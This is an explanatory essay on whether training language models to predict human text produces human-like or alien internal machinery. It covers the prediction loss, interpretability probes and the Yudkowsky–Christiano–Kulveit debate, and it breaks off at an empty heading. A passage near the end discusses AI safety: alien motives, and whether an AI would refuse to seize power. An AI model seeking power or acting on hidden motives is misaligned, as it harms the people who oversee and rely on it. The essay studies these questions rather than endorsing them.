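# Does predicting human text favour simple non-human machinery over a faithful model of human minds?

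## What is a language model trained to do, and what would count as modelling a mind?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of it. The best-known examples, such as GPT, Claude and Llama, are large neural networks, made of simple arithmetic units whose connection strengths, or weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Most of the training text comes from people, in web pages, books, forum threads and film subtitles, and what people write depends on what they believe, want and feel. Researchers disagree about what kind of internal machinery learning to predict this text produces. The most efficient way to predict people may be to represent their states of mind, or even to reproduce their thinking, or a compact procedure unlike any human mind may predict the text equally well with fewer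 resources.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes three common pictures of an AI assistant: a shallow pattern-matcher, an alien creature with inscrutable goals, and something like a digital human. If the digital-human picture is roughly right, human psychology is a guide to how AI systems will behave in untested situations, but if it is wrong, predictions based on human psychology could be badly mistaken.

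### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are strings of characters that may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which are not the places where most readers would divide the word.

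Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), illustrates next-word prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". An imaginary model with only four words to choose from gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". In training, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next in the real text, so it is zero if that probability was 1. If the next word was "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53.

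The average of these penalties over a text of T predictions is the prediction loss, also called cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this average. It repeats this step over enormous collections of text, such as Dolma, an open English training set of three trillion tokens.

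The average loss depends on all the probabilities a model assigns, so a good first guess is not enough. Suppose people continue the phrase in the proportions above. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of about 1.21. An overconfident model that assigns 0.97 to "all" and 0.01 to each of the other words ranks the same word first, but its average loss is about 2.59. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. The formula has no term for truth, understanding or minds, so these can matter to training only by improving the probabilities.

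### Inside a transformer

Today's large language models are nearly all transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers and then passes the list through a fixed stack of layers; GPT-3, for instance, has 96. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running list the residual stream and treat it as a shared channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, write the update at layer ℓ as

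h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention + feed-forward

where h is the residual stream. The attention part looks back at earlier tokens and copies information from them to the present position. The feed-forward part works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

Without attention, a model could use only the current token, so it might learn little more than that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With attention, earlier context can change what a token stands for. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the numbers that represent "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier.

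Two limits of this design affect what kind of machinery training can produce. First, a model applies the same number of layers to every token, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a long calculation, so it can take more steps only by writing more tokens. Second, the stream has little room for the results it has to carry. It can be tens of thousands of numbers wide in a large model, but Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many artificial neurons as the stream has dimensions.

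### Base models and assistants

A base model is a network trained only on next-token prediction. It continues documents of every kind, including those whose writers are rude, mistaken or fictional. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as having two stages. Developers first train the model on example instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better.

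To illustrate what a base model can do, Marks and colleagues present a short story that begins with their prompt and continues with output from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he has been pursuing the same post for months. He gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues hold that such a continuation requires a model of what Linda and David believe and want. The quality of the story cannot settle this disputed claim, because both sides expect a good predictor to produce a fluent continuation.

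Base models give more direct evidence than assistants of what prediction alone produces. If an assistant sounds sympathetic, that may be because of the human text it learned to predict or because later training favoured sympathetic answers.

### Three standards of faithfulness

Suppose Dan has forgotten to pick up his friend Rosa from the station for the third time this month. She has waited an hour in the rain. He texts an apology, and a language model has to predict her reply.

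The weakest standard is *matching what people write*. If people in Rosa's position answer "It's fine." three times in ten, the model should give that reply a probability of about 0.3, and be equally accurate about angrier and kinder replies. How it arrives at these probabilities doesn't matter, so a vast table of past exchanges would meet this standard, at least when the new exchange resembled an old one.

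*Tracking mental states* requires more. The model's internal numbers must include a variable that represents Rosa's anger and rises with each broken promise, and the model's predictions must depend on it. The same variable would make the curt full stop more probable now and a refusal of Dan's next invitation more probable tomorrow. The model does not have to be angry itself. It must also track beliefs. If the story has already revealed that Dan was in hospital, the model must keep that fact separate from Rosa's belief that he forgot.

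The strongest standard is *working by human methods*. Rosa might take the lapse as a slight, grow angry, think of saying so, decide against it and type two words. A model would meet the standard if its computation went through corresponding steps, each depending on the one before. But we could compare the model with more than one human method. An onlooker guessing Rosa's reply may imagine being in her place, or may remember how she reacted last time.

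These standards correspond loosely to a scheme from cognitive science. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing system needs to be explained at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures that approximate that solution. The implementation level describes the physical parts. In the paper's comparison with flight, all birds face the same aerodynamic problem, but species differ in how they flap and soar.

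Matching what people write is a standard at the computational level. The other two standards are at the algorithmic level. Tracking mental states concerns only the representations, while working by human methods also concerns the procedure. None of the three concerns the implementation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, gives the example of an algorithm that could be run as Python code on a laptop or carried out by a person sorting index cards. So the fact that a model runs on silicon is not, by itself, a reason to think it doesn't use a human method.

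The problem that a system was trained on can still affect its behaviour. Ku and colleagues recount a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. How often people write a number would not affect a sound counting procedure. The result suggests that GPT-4 favoured probable text even in a task where probability was irrelevant, though it doesn't show whether the model had no correct count or had one and gave it too little weight.

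### Simple, non-human and accurate

A simple training objective does not imply simple machinery. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, yet a person doing sums is thinking about the sums. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar comparison, noting that territory and social bonds grew out of the same simple criterion. The analogy shows that a simple objective can produce complex machinery, but only experiments can show whether it did so in a given model.

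"Simple machinery" is ambiguous too. It can mean a procedure that takes few bits to describe, few steps to run or few dimensions to store, and a procedure that is simple in one of these ways may be complex in another. Astral Codex Ten reports a finding from Anthropic about how Claude predicts line breaks, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already has. Using one dimension for each possible count would be easy to describe, but a line of a hundred characters would need a hundred dimensions. A single number that grows with the count would need only one dimension, but the model could not distinguish nearby counts precisely enough. Training instead produced a set of helix-like curves in six dimensions, which the model rotates to compare counts. This method needs few dimensions but is hard to describe, and a typist would not recognise it as their own.

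A model can be both non-human and faithful. A weather model consists of grids of pressure, temperature and wind, and equations that step them forward in time. It is faithful to a storm if its variables correspond to the storm's and change as the storm changes. In the same way, a transformer could represent Rosa's anger correctly in a form that no brain uses. Human methods don't guarantee an accurate model either, since people often misread their friends. Simple non-human machinery could match what people write and track their mental states, so it rules out faithfulness only if faithfulness means working by human methods.

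### What probes, features and causal interventions can show

Researchers can test the weakest standard from behaviour alone. For the others, they have to examine the model's internal numbers, most commonly with a probe. To build a probe for anger, a researcher would run a model on many messages that people have labelled angry or calm, record the residual stream for each, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups. If the classifier also sorts new messages correctly, the stream contains information about anger in an easily readable form. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that sorted true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using the twelfth layer of a small Llama model.

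The model may not use the information that a probe finds, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies as a main limitation of the method. An angry message contains angry words, so a probe may detect only the vocabulary and nothing about the writer. A sufficiently complex probe may also compute the property from information that the model never combines, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations. They add that a low score does not prove that the information is absent.

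Experiments have found that probes can detect information a model does not use and miss information it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations between images did not affect the answer. In middle layers, swapping them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a probe for truth in language models and found that the components most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

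Causal interventions address this gap by changing the internal numbers and watching the output. One kind removes whatever lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If deleting the anger direction makes "It's fine." less probable as Rosa's reply, the model was probably relying on that direction. Another intervention, patching, copies the relevant part of the stream from one text into another, for example from the story in which Dan forgot into one in which he arrived on time. If Rosa's predicted reply then turns cold, the copied part carried something the model uses.

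These tests can mislead. Predictions may survive a deletion because the model keeps the same information elsewhere, or change because the deletion damaged something nearby. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains what each kind of result supports, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be read from a given layer. A successful intervention supports the claim that changes there alter refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not establish that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

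Barez and colleagues use "feature" only for a structure in a model's internal numbers, often a direction, that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Many features in the literature began as patterns that an automatic method extracted and somebody then named, and Joshi and colleagues point out that automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure. The search is also biased, because most researchers look for concepts that people can readily name and few look for those that have no human description. Marks and colleagues concede that this may make the evidence favour their own view. A long list of human-sounding features is good evidence that a model represents those concepts, but much weaker evidence that most of its machinery consists of such features.

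Showing that a model works by human methods is harder than showing that it has any single feature. A researcher would need to intervene on several successive steps to show that each one feeds into the next. The researcher would also need an independent account of the steps people go through, and psychologists have no agreed account for something like Rosa's two-word reply.

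## Why would a predictor of people not think like a person?

Many people assume that a language model can't become cleverer than the people whose writing it learns from. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that this confuses predicting a text with producing one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, also drew a further conclusion, that a model which learns to predict people will probably not think like them. He and Nate Soares developed this point in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page headed *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* (an LLM is a large language model). Together the two texts give an argument with five premises:

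1. Predicting a text can take abilities that its writer did not need.
2. Predicting what a person will do is different work from doing it.
3. A model has to predict in one quick pass what people may have spent hours writing.
4. A predictor that entered the state of the person it was predicting would predict worse.
5. People can use their own brains as a template for other people's, but a language model starts without one.

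Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should not expect a model trained to predict human text to become much like a human as it learns to act like one.

Yudkowsky argues that a good predictor of people would not work by human methods, even though it must track their mental states. He describes text as the shadow of the writer's thoughts, and holds that a model has to represent those thoughts to give the true next word a high probability. But he thinks it will represent them from the outside, as someone predicts how a flint will chip without behaving like a flint.

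The premises establish that accurate prediction does not require human-like thinking. Showing this takes only one possible predictor that is accurate and works differently, and a weather model shows that a predictor can be accurate without resembling what it predicts. Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion, that it "would be surprising" if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. This is a claim about which of the many possible predictors training will find. Most replies to him accept the weaker conclusion and dispute the stronger one.

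### Abilities the writer did not need

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, as in "2021, 43, 47". The writer chose 43 and 47 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right gets 2021 first, so it has to factorise 2021 to predict the primes. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to factorise the product on an ordinary computer.

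Yudkowsky's second example uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can publish a code followed by the text it came from, but to predict the text from the code, a model would have to break the function. Ordinary documents contain milder cases. A scientist writing a results section has already run the experiment, and a reporter has seen what happened, but the model has to predict the outcome from the preceding text.

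Tom Shlomi pointed out in a comment under Yudkowsky's post that a predictor would need to outdo the process that produced its text only if some documents described effects before their causes. Writers often do this. A chess book, for example, may name the winner and then list the moves, so a sufficiently good predictor could be prompted with "White wins" and produce stronger moves than the players it learned from. Another commenter, titotal, doubted that this would improve its play much, because a model that had seen only human games would still be matching patterns in human chess and would lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win.

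These examples show that the prediction task has no ceiling at human ability, but they show much less about what a real model learns. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), made this point in the same thread with a variant of rock paper scissors. You see your opponent's move in advance, but it is encrypted with RSA, a standard scheme that relies on the difficulty of factorising large numbers. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if you train a program on the game and it wins 33% of the time, it has done no better than chance, and you learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play. Language models are also far from perfect prediction. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task was probably much easier than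 reaching human performance on the human task.

Yudkowsky had called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that this comparison is wrong because brains also work partly to reduce their errors in predicting sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. He gave the example of a friend who had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that reported the Higgs particle. The friend's brain needed a model that could predict what a complicated set of detectors and computers would output after enormous numbers of collisions. Kulveit thought people and GPTs differ in the data they predict, their architecture and the limits on their resources. He thought these differences could lead either to human-like thinking or to a highly non-human way of predicting the same output.

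The first premise therefore refutes the idea that models must stop at human level, as it was originally meant to, but it gives little support to the claim that they use non-human methods. For example, a machine could do long division a million times faster than any person and still use the same method people use.

### Predicting a mistake without making it

People make mistakes when they write, and training rewards a model for predicting those mistakes. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows you well enough to guess which errors you will make. She can play you, errors included, without being as error-prone as you are. She has to know more than you do, because you don't foresee your own errors.

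His most extreme case is a person who makes up nonsense words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps read everything the speaker ever posted online, and gives "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next. If "mongo" is a single token, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. A predictor that gave it one chance in a million would have a penalty of about 13.8. Predicting "mongo" as well as the imagined mind does would take extraordinary ability, but the speaker needed no special ability to say it, since anything they said would have counted as their next word.

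Kulveit replied that a mind this good at guessing random words belongs to the realm of "weird and incomprehensible Gods", and that a predictor with limited resources would not try to guess them. Once the context shows that somebody is making up words at random, further effort barely improves the predictions. He called the real problem one of cognitive economy, meaning how to divide limited computation to reduce prediction error the most. On this view, a predictor should put its effort into people's systematic mistakes, since random ones are hardly worth pursuing. Kulveit suggested that the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to emulate the process that led to it.

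Suppose a pupil never carries when adding. For 47 + 38, she adds 7 and 8, writes the 5, forgets the 1, adds 4 and 3, and gets 75. A predictor could store her answers to all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but it would be much simpler to add the columns as she does and leave out the carry. If she also makes a random slip in one sum out of twenty, there is no process behind the slips worth copying, and the predictor can do no better than spread 5% of its probability over answers other than the one her method gives.

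This supports Kulveit only up to a point, because a second method is just as short. The predictor could work out the correct sum, 85, and subtract ten whenever the units add up to ten or more. It would give the same answer as the pupil every time, but like Yudkowsky's actress, it would know the right answer and adjust it to fit the character. A preference for short methods rules out the table of 8,100 entries, but it gives no reason to expect the pupil's method rather than this one.

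Yudkowsky also argues that the main difficulty in predicting text is working out who is speaking. To predict Rosa's reply to Dan's apology, a model has to infer from a few lines whether she is someone who writes "It's fine." when she means the opposite. Yudkowsky guesses that this inference is noticeably harder than producing the reply once the speaker is known, so he rejects the idea of a machine that can simulate anyone and needs only a little extra help to choose the right person. Christiano agreed that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" is probably a bad description of what GPT does, but added that much of the model's ability might still come from copying human thought processes. The method a model uses to identify the speaker need not resemble the speaker's thinking, but it could still be one that people use, such as a detective's reasoning.

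### One pass for hours of work

A writer can spend days on a page and change the opening after finding the right ending. A language model predicts each token of the finished page in a fixed number of steps, which Yudkowsky put at 200 "or however many layers it's got" for GPT-4. His example is a rap battle that took somebody an hour to write. To get the lowest loss, a model would have to predict every line on the fly.

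The limit on steps supports the idea of non-human machinery better than the hash codes do, because it applies to every real transformer. If the writer tried forty rhymes and kept one, the model cannot go through the same forty trials before predicting the rhyme. It has to find a shortcut, such as narrowing down many candidates in parallel. But people take shortcuts too, and Kulveit noted that some can improvise a rap battle. The model also gets a new pass for every token, so if the writer set out their reasoning line by line, each pass can use the intermediate results already on the page. How far the model has to depart from the writer's method therefore depends on how much of it the writer wrote down.

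The training objective also rewards a model for predicting things that people ignore. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A human reader sees a question about which country Nairobi is in, but the prediction loss gives the country's name no more weight than "rainy" after "It was a", where nothing of interest depends on the answer. A model with limited capacity will allocate it according to this loss, so it may devote much of that capacity to regularities in text that no human reader would think worth learning.

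Christiano's main contribution was to distinguish two ways a model might do its most useful thinking. It might do this thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, working out what is true by its own means and then what a person would write about it. Or it might do it *via* predicting what a human would say, having learned to copy the useful steps people take. Those steps would then lead it to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people to them. The loss alone does not determine which of these a model does.

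Christiano proposed a test that compares two ways of using a model to forecast how a news story will turn out. In the first, the model predicts the outcome directly. In the second, it predicts what a person would write while thinking step by step about what will happen next. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from predicting human reasoning, rather than being an ability it already had and used to make those predictions. In 2023 Christiano expected a mixed result. The direct method would benefit from the model's tacit knowledge of news stories, which people lack, but he thought that imitating human steps was the most useful approach for most economically valuable tasks.

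If the second method forecasts better, the reason may be that writing out the steps gives the model more passes, and so more computation, whether or not the steps resemble human reasoning. A fair test would also give the model the same number of extra tokens with no reasoning in them. Christiano thought that in the limit of perfect prediction the copied steps would be useless except as a tiny amount of additional computation. But he expected AI to transform the world long before that limit, so he called the question empirical for the first models to have that effect.

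### The actress in the bar

In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the actress, who now has to learn to predict each drunk in one bar individually. Imitating an average drunk convincingly isn't enough, because a language model has to predict the exact next word in a particular text. They write that it would be foolish to expect this to make her permanently drunk. She might develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, but she herself would stay sober.

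They then add a process like machine learning to the story, in which somebody keeps adjusting the actress's brain and retains the changes that improve her predictions. A change that made her drunk would make her thinking sloppy. She might mix up two customers, and as her predictions got worse, the adjuster would learn to avoid such changes. Likewise, a model can learn from many accounts of psychedelic trips without its own processing becoming disordered. Disordered processing might lead it to predict that someone writing in English would continue in Chinese.

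This is a good argument against the crude idea that the whole model takes on the state of whoever it is predicting, but it leaves a good deal open. Drunkenness is an example unusually favourable to the argument, because alcohol impairs almost every kind of thinking, including the kind the actress needs for her work. Other human states would not interfere with that work. Reasoning carefully, for example, would help her predict the next line of a careful proof.

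A human-like process could also run in one part of a model while the rest did other work. To predict Rosa, a model might go through something like the steps of taking offence and holding back a complaint, without letting them affect how it parsed Dan's grammar. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule this out, since they accept that running a simulation forward is sometimes the most effective practical way to predict. They claim only that the simulation does not usually "leak out" and turn the predictor into the thing it predicts. A model with such a component would count as working by human methods for that part of its task, even if nothing else in it was human.

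Unlike a language model, the actress also has a complete mind before she enters the bar. Training builds whatever does the predicting in a model, largely from text by the people it has to predict. The analogy depends on there being a performer separate from the parts, which is in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares point to another difference. A human actress playing an angry woman has at least felt anger and may draw on it. They argue that a model has no such experience, so its convincing performance gives us even less reason to infer real anger.

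Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people predict each other by a kind of imitation. To predict how Alice will behave when she is angry, I can let part of myself become angry and see what I would do. This works because Alice and I have the same basic brain structure, so my brain can serve as a template for hers. A language model starts with no such template. It has to learn from trillions of tokens to predict many different minds that are nothing like it at the outset, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that becoming angry itself will not be the most effective way for it to learn what anger is. They add that efficient reasoning about an uncertain event seldom looks like a detailed simulation of it, because a good reasoner keeps track of many possibilities. Rosa may be furious, tired or secretly relieved, and the model's probabilities have to cover all three.

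The missing template matters most at the beginning of training, since a model may learn one later. Because all human writers share a brain structure, one general account of how people react, with a few adjustments for each writer, would take far less space than a separate account of every person on the internet. Kulveit's point about cognitive economy favours such a shared account but does not determine how it would work inside. The account might go through the steps that an angry person goes through, or it might resemble the knowledge of an observer who has never been angry but has read a great deal about people who were.

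### Similar mistakes and alien text

The 2023 post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, which builds on Yudkowsky's, argues that language models' mistakes often look human but are weak evidence that the models work like people. It discusses a model from the GPT-3 family that had to continue the transcript of a session in the programming language Python, in which the computer seemed to be giving faulty output. The model's guesses might match those of a person in a hurry. But there are many ways to arrive at a wrong answer, and two systems that perform about equally well on a task can make similar mistakes without sharing a method.

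Another reason to discount the resemblance is that human mistakes are in the training text, and the loss rewards any model that predicts them, whatever its machinery. Both sides of the dispute should therefore expect a good predictor to reproduce common human errors. Errors on material that no person has written about would be more informative. A commenter under the post suggested training both people and a transformer on an unfamiliar sequence to see whether they made the same kinds of mistakes. He expected some similarity because he thought GPTs do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgements. The post's author found the idea interesting, but doubted that any comparison of errors would be convincing without also examining the mechanisms that produced them.

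Another of the post's examples shows that a predictor need not work the same way as the thing it predicts. A programmer can often predict what a short Python program will print by working through it mentally. The computer gets the same result by translating the program into machine instructions and executing them one by one, which no programmer does in their head.

The post also describes a thought experiment in which an alien civilisation has its own internet and a transformer is trained on the aliens' text. The model might think like the aliens, or it might predict their text by much the same mechanisms that our models use to predict ours. If it would have more in common with our models than with the aliens, then a model's thinking depends more on what kind of system it is and how it learns than on who wrote its training text. The post allows for a third possibility, that humans, aliens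 and both kinds of model all think in very similar ways in some important sense.

In 2026 a commenter under the post by Marks and colleagues restated the thought experiment as a bet. He would still wager that a model trained on alien text would resemble Earth's models, in its behaviour and internally, more than Earth's models resemble humans. Asked for examples, he said that a language model writes a whole file of code from beginning to end without tiring or getting bored, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, starts each session with no memory except notes and summaries. He knew no human who worked like this. He added that mathematics and science would be nearly the same in human and alien text, and that they probably account for a large part of what models can do.

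The person he was arguing with accepted the points about tirelessness and memory, but thought that most of a model's behaviour depends on its data. A neural network trained on pictures with randomly shuffled labels will memorise them, but what it learns is useless for new pictures. A network of the same kind trained on the true labels can classify pictures it has never seen, so the procedure a network learns must depend on the data. By the same reasoning, a model trained on English would learn different algorithms from one trained on Klingon, the language of a fictional species in *Star Trek*. The English model could predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma, but the Klingon model could not, because it would have learned nothing about humans.

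Each of them may be right about a different part of the machinery. The shared traits in the bet come mostly from the transformer's design and from how people deploy it. Machinery for copying an earlier name or closing a bracket may well be in both models. But a variable that rises when a friend breaks a promise would be useful only to a model whose text came from creatures who make promises and mind when others break them. Nobody could win the bet as it stands, because it compares total similarities without a way to weigh a shared lack of fatigue against a shared idea of resentment.

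### At what level should we compare them?

Yudkowsky ends his post by saying that GPTs are neither imitators nor simulators. The second word recalls "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which Anthropic lists among the sources of its persona selection model. Janus compares a trained predictor to the laws of physics, because it has learned how one state of a text leads to the next, as the laws describe how one state of the world leads to the next. Running the model forward produces characters, much as running a physical simulation produces weather. In *Janus Simulators*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of GPT-3 writing that it likes him. He argues that it is neither sincere nor lying, because it is predicting how a certain character would answer. If the character were Darth Vader, it would threaten to destroy him.

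Yudkowsky and janus disagree less than the slogan suggests. Both distinguish the model from the character it writes. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play a drunk while sober, and janus compares it to the laws of physics, which are not human. Janus's view also doesn't require a detailed simulation of anyone's brain, since the model's rules apply to text. It leaves open how much human-like thinking goes into producing a character, which is the question Christiano's distinction addresses.

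In his later Astral Codex Ten essay comparing training with evolution, Alexander adds that the dispute often mixes up levels of description. He draws on predictive coding, an influential neuroscience theory that the brain learns by trying to predict its next sensory input. A child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", yet nobody concludes that the child is merely predicting sounds. Strange low-level machinery shouldn't count against human-like thinking either, because the human brain has it too. Alexander found a study suggesting that the cells that help us keep track of our location use doughnut-shaped structures in a many-dimensional space, which sound about as odd as the helical curves in Claude.

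This weakens any inference from "the task is prediction" or "the circuits look bizarre" to "the thinking is alien", but it does not show that the thinking is human. Alexander calls the brain's learning a close but inexact analogue of a language model's, and he allows for algorithmic differences, some possibly important. He also claims that both look like "good, normal thinking" at the middle level, where a person would remember to carry the one, but defenders of human methods need to demonstrate this.

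The level of description also matters for AI safety. Yudkowsky and Soares's book claims that current methods will produce AIs driven by a complicated mix of strange, inhuman motives. In reply, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith is also unsure that AIs' motives will be so alien, partly because AIs learn from human text so early. Natural selection could not have aimed our motives directly at reproductive fitness, because our ancestors had no such concept. A language model, however, acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before its developers try to make it honest and helpful, which makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. He grants that understanding a concept is different from caring about it.

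Carlsmith also asks what "alien" means. He points out that human behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics too, and he does not think it matters much if a model's heuristics work differently inside. He looks at how the whole system behaves, especially in situations unlike those it was trained on. Yudkowsky's 2023 post is instead about how models think. A model could behave as people do in many new situations without using human methods, so Carlsmith's evidence that today's assistants behave well does not refute Yudkowsky's claim. That evidence also comes from post-trained assistants, not base models.

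He concedes it is quite plausible that the motives of current AIs would look very strange if we really understood them, and some of the reasoning that models have written out during safety tests gave him a "creepy" sense of an alien mind. But he compares such systems with image classifiers, which can be fooled by altered pictures that would fool no human and are still reliable enough for many practical uses. He thinks an AI that consistently refused to seize power, even if its reasons for refusing were unfamiliar, would be safe enough to help with research on making later systems safer. He still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such refusals from AIs smarter than people, partly because strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation.

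## How much about minds does the prediction loss require a model to learn?

Yudkowsky holds that a model has to represent a writer's thoughts to predict the text well. The mathematics of the prediction loss shows how far this is true. Suppose people continue a text h with probabilities P, and a model gives the probabilities Q. Since −log Q equals −log P + log(P/Q), the expected loss on the next token x splits into two parts:

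Σ P(x|h) × (−log Q(x|h)) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The entropy, H(P) = −Σ P log P, is the loss that remains even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. The divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), is the extra loss from using Q when the true probabilities are P, and it is zero only if the two agree. For the words "So long and thanks for", the entropy was 1.21, and the overconfident model's loss of 2.59 is that entropy plus a divergence of 1.38.

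This formula uses nothing about the model except its probabilities, so two models that give the same probabilities after every text have the same loss, however differently they work inside. For example, the two ways of predicting the pupil who never carries have identical losses on her homework. The loss therefore cannot require a model to work by human methods, though it can require it to use certain information.

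### A predictor of moods

Multiplying next-token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole continuation. A model with no divergence after any text therefore has the right probabilities for the entire future, as well as for the next token. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of prediction in chaotic systems, describes the information this takes. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same predictive state, or causal state, if

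P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future text.

A perfect predictor can treat two text histories alike if they imply the same probabilities for all the text that could follow. Otherwise, its predictions after the two histories must differ at some point.

Consider a writer who is either calm or angry and who keeps the same mood from one token to the next with probability 0.9. When angry, the writer types "!" with probability 0.8, and when calm, with probability 0.1. A predictor starts with even odds on the two moods, so it gives the first "!" a probability of 0.45. If an exclamation mark appears, Bayes' rule gives

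belief in anger = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

The mood may change before the next token, so the belief falls to 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.81. The probability that the next token is "!" is then 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.67.

The best predictor has to update its belief about the mood after each token, in order, because the more recent token is better evidence of the present mood. The probability of another "!" is 0.44 after "!" followed by a full stop, but 0.57 after a full stop followed by "!". Counting exclamation marks would miss this difference, since both sequences contain one.

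This predictor holds a belief about the writer's mood. The writer is always either calm or angry, so a belief of 0.81 measures the predictor's confidence that the writer is angry, not a degree of anger. One bit is enough to record the writer's mood, but the predictor's belief takes a slightly different value after almost every new history. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that generating a text usually takes a much smaller mechanism than predicting it.

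Anger could be divided further into hurt and indignation. If hurt and indignant writers type "!" equally often and are equally likely to calm down, their text will never distinguish them. A predictor with one variable for both then has the same loss as one with two, so distinguishing them does not lower the loss. If hurt lasted longer than indignation, the prediction for the next token would still be the same for both, but later text would differ and the distinction would matter. Likewise, the predictor would need no variable for whether a writer is only pretending to be angry if the pretence produced exactly the same text as real anger, both at the time and afterwards.

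### The price of a distinction

Most differences between people's states of mind leave some trace in what they write, but many of these traces are faint. Learning a difference lowers a model's loss only as much as it improves the model's predictions. Suppose a model gives some token a probability of 0.5, and distinguishing between two moods would let it assign 0.6 in half of the cases and 0.4 in the other half. Where the distinction applies, the expected loss falls from 1 bit to 0.971, a reduction of 0.029 bits. For small shifts in probability, the reduction grows with the square of the shift, so halving the shift from 0.1 to 0.05 would lower the loss by only about 0.007 bits.

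If the distinction applies at one token in a thousand, the average saving is 0.000029 bits per token. Over ten trillion tokens, that comes to about 290 million bits, or 36 megabytes. By this measure, learning even a subtle fact about people helps a predictor considerably, provided that the saving outweighs the storage and computation the machinery for it requires.

However, each training step uses only one batch of the text, so it does not reflect this total. In a batch of a million tokens, the distinction would reduce a loss of millions of bits by about 29 bits. The training signal for learning it is weak compared with the signal for learning common words and grammar, and random variation between batches can obscure it.

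### Looking for beliefs in small transformers

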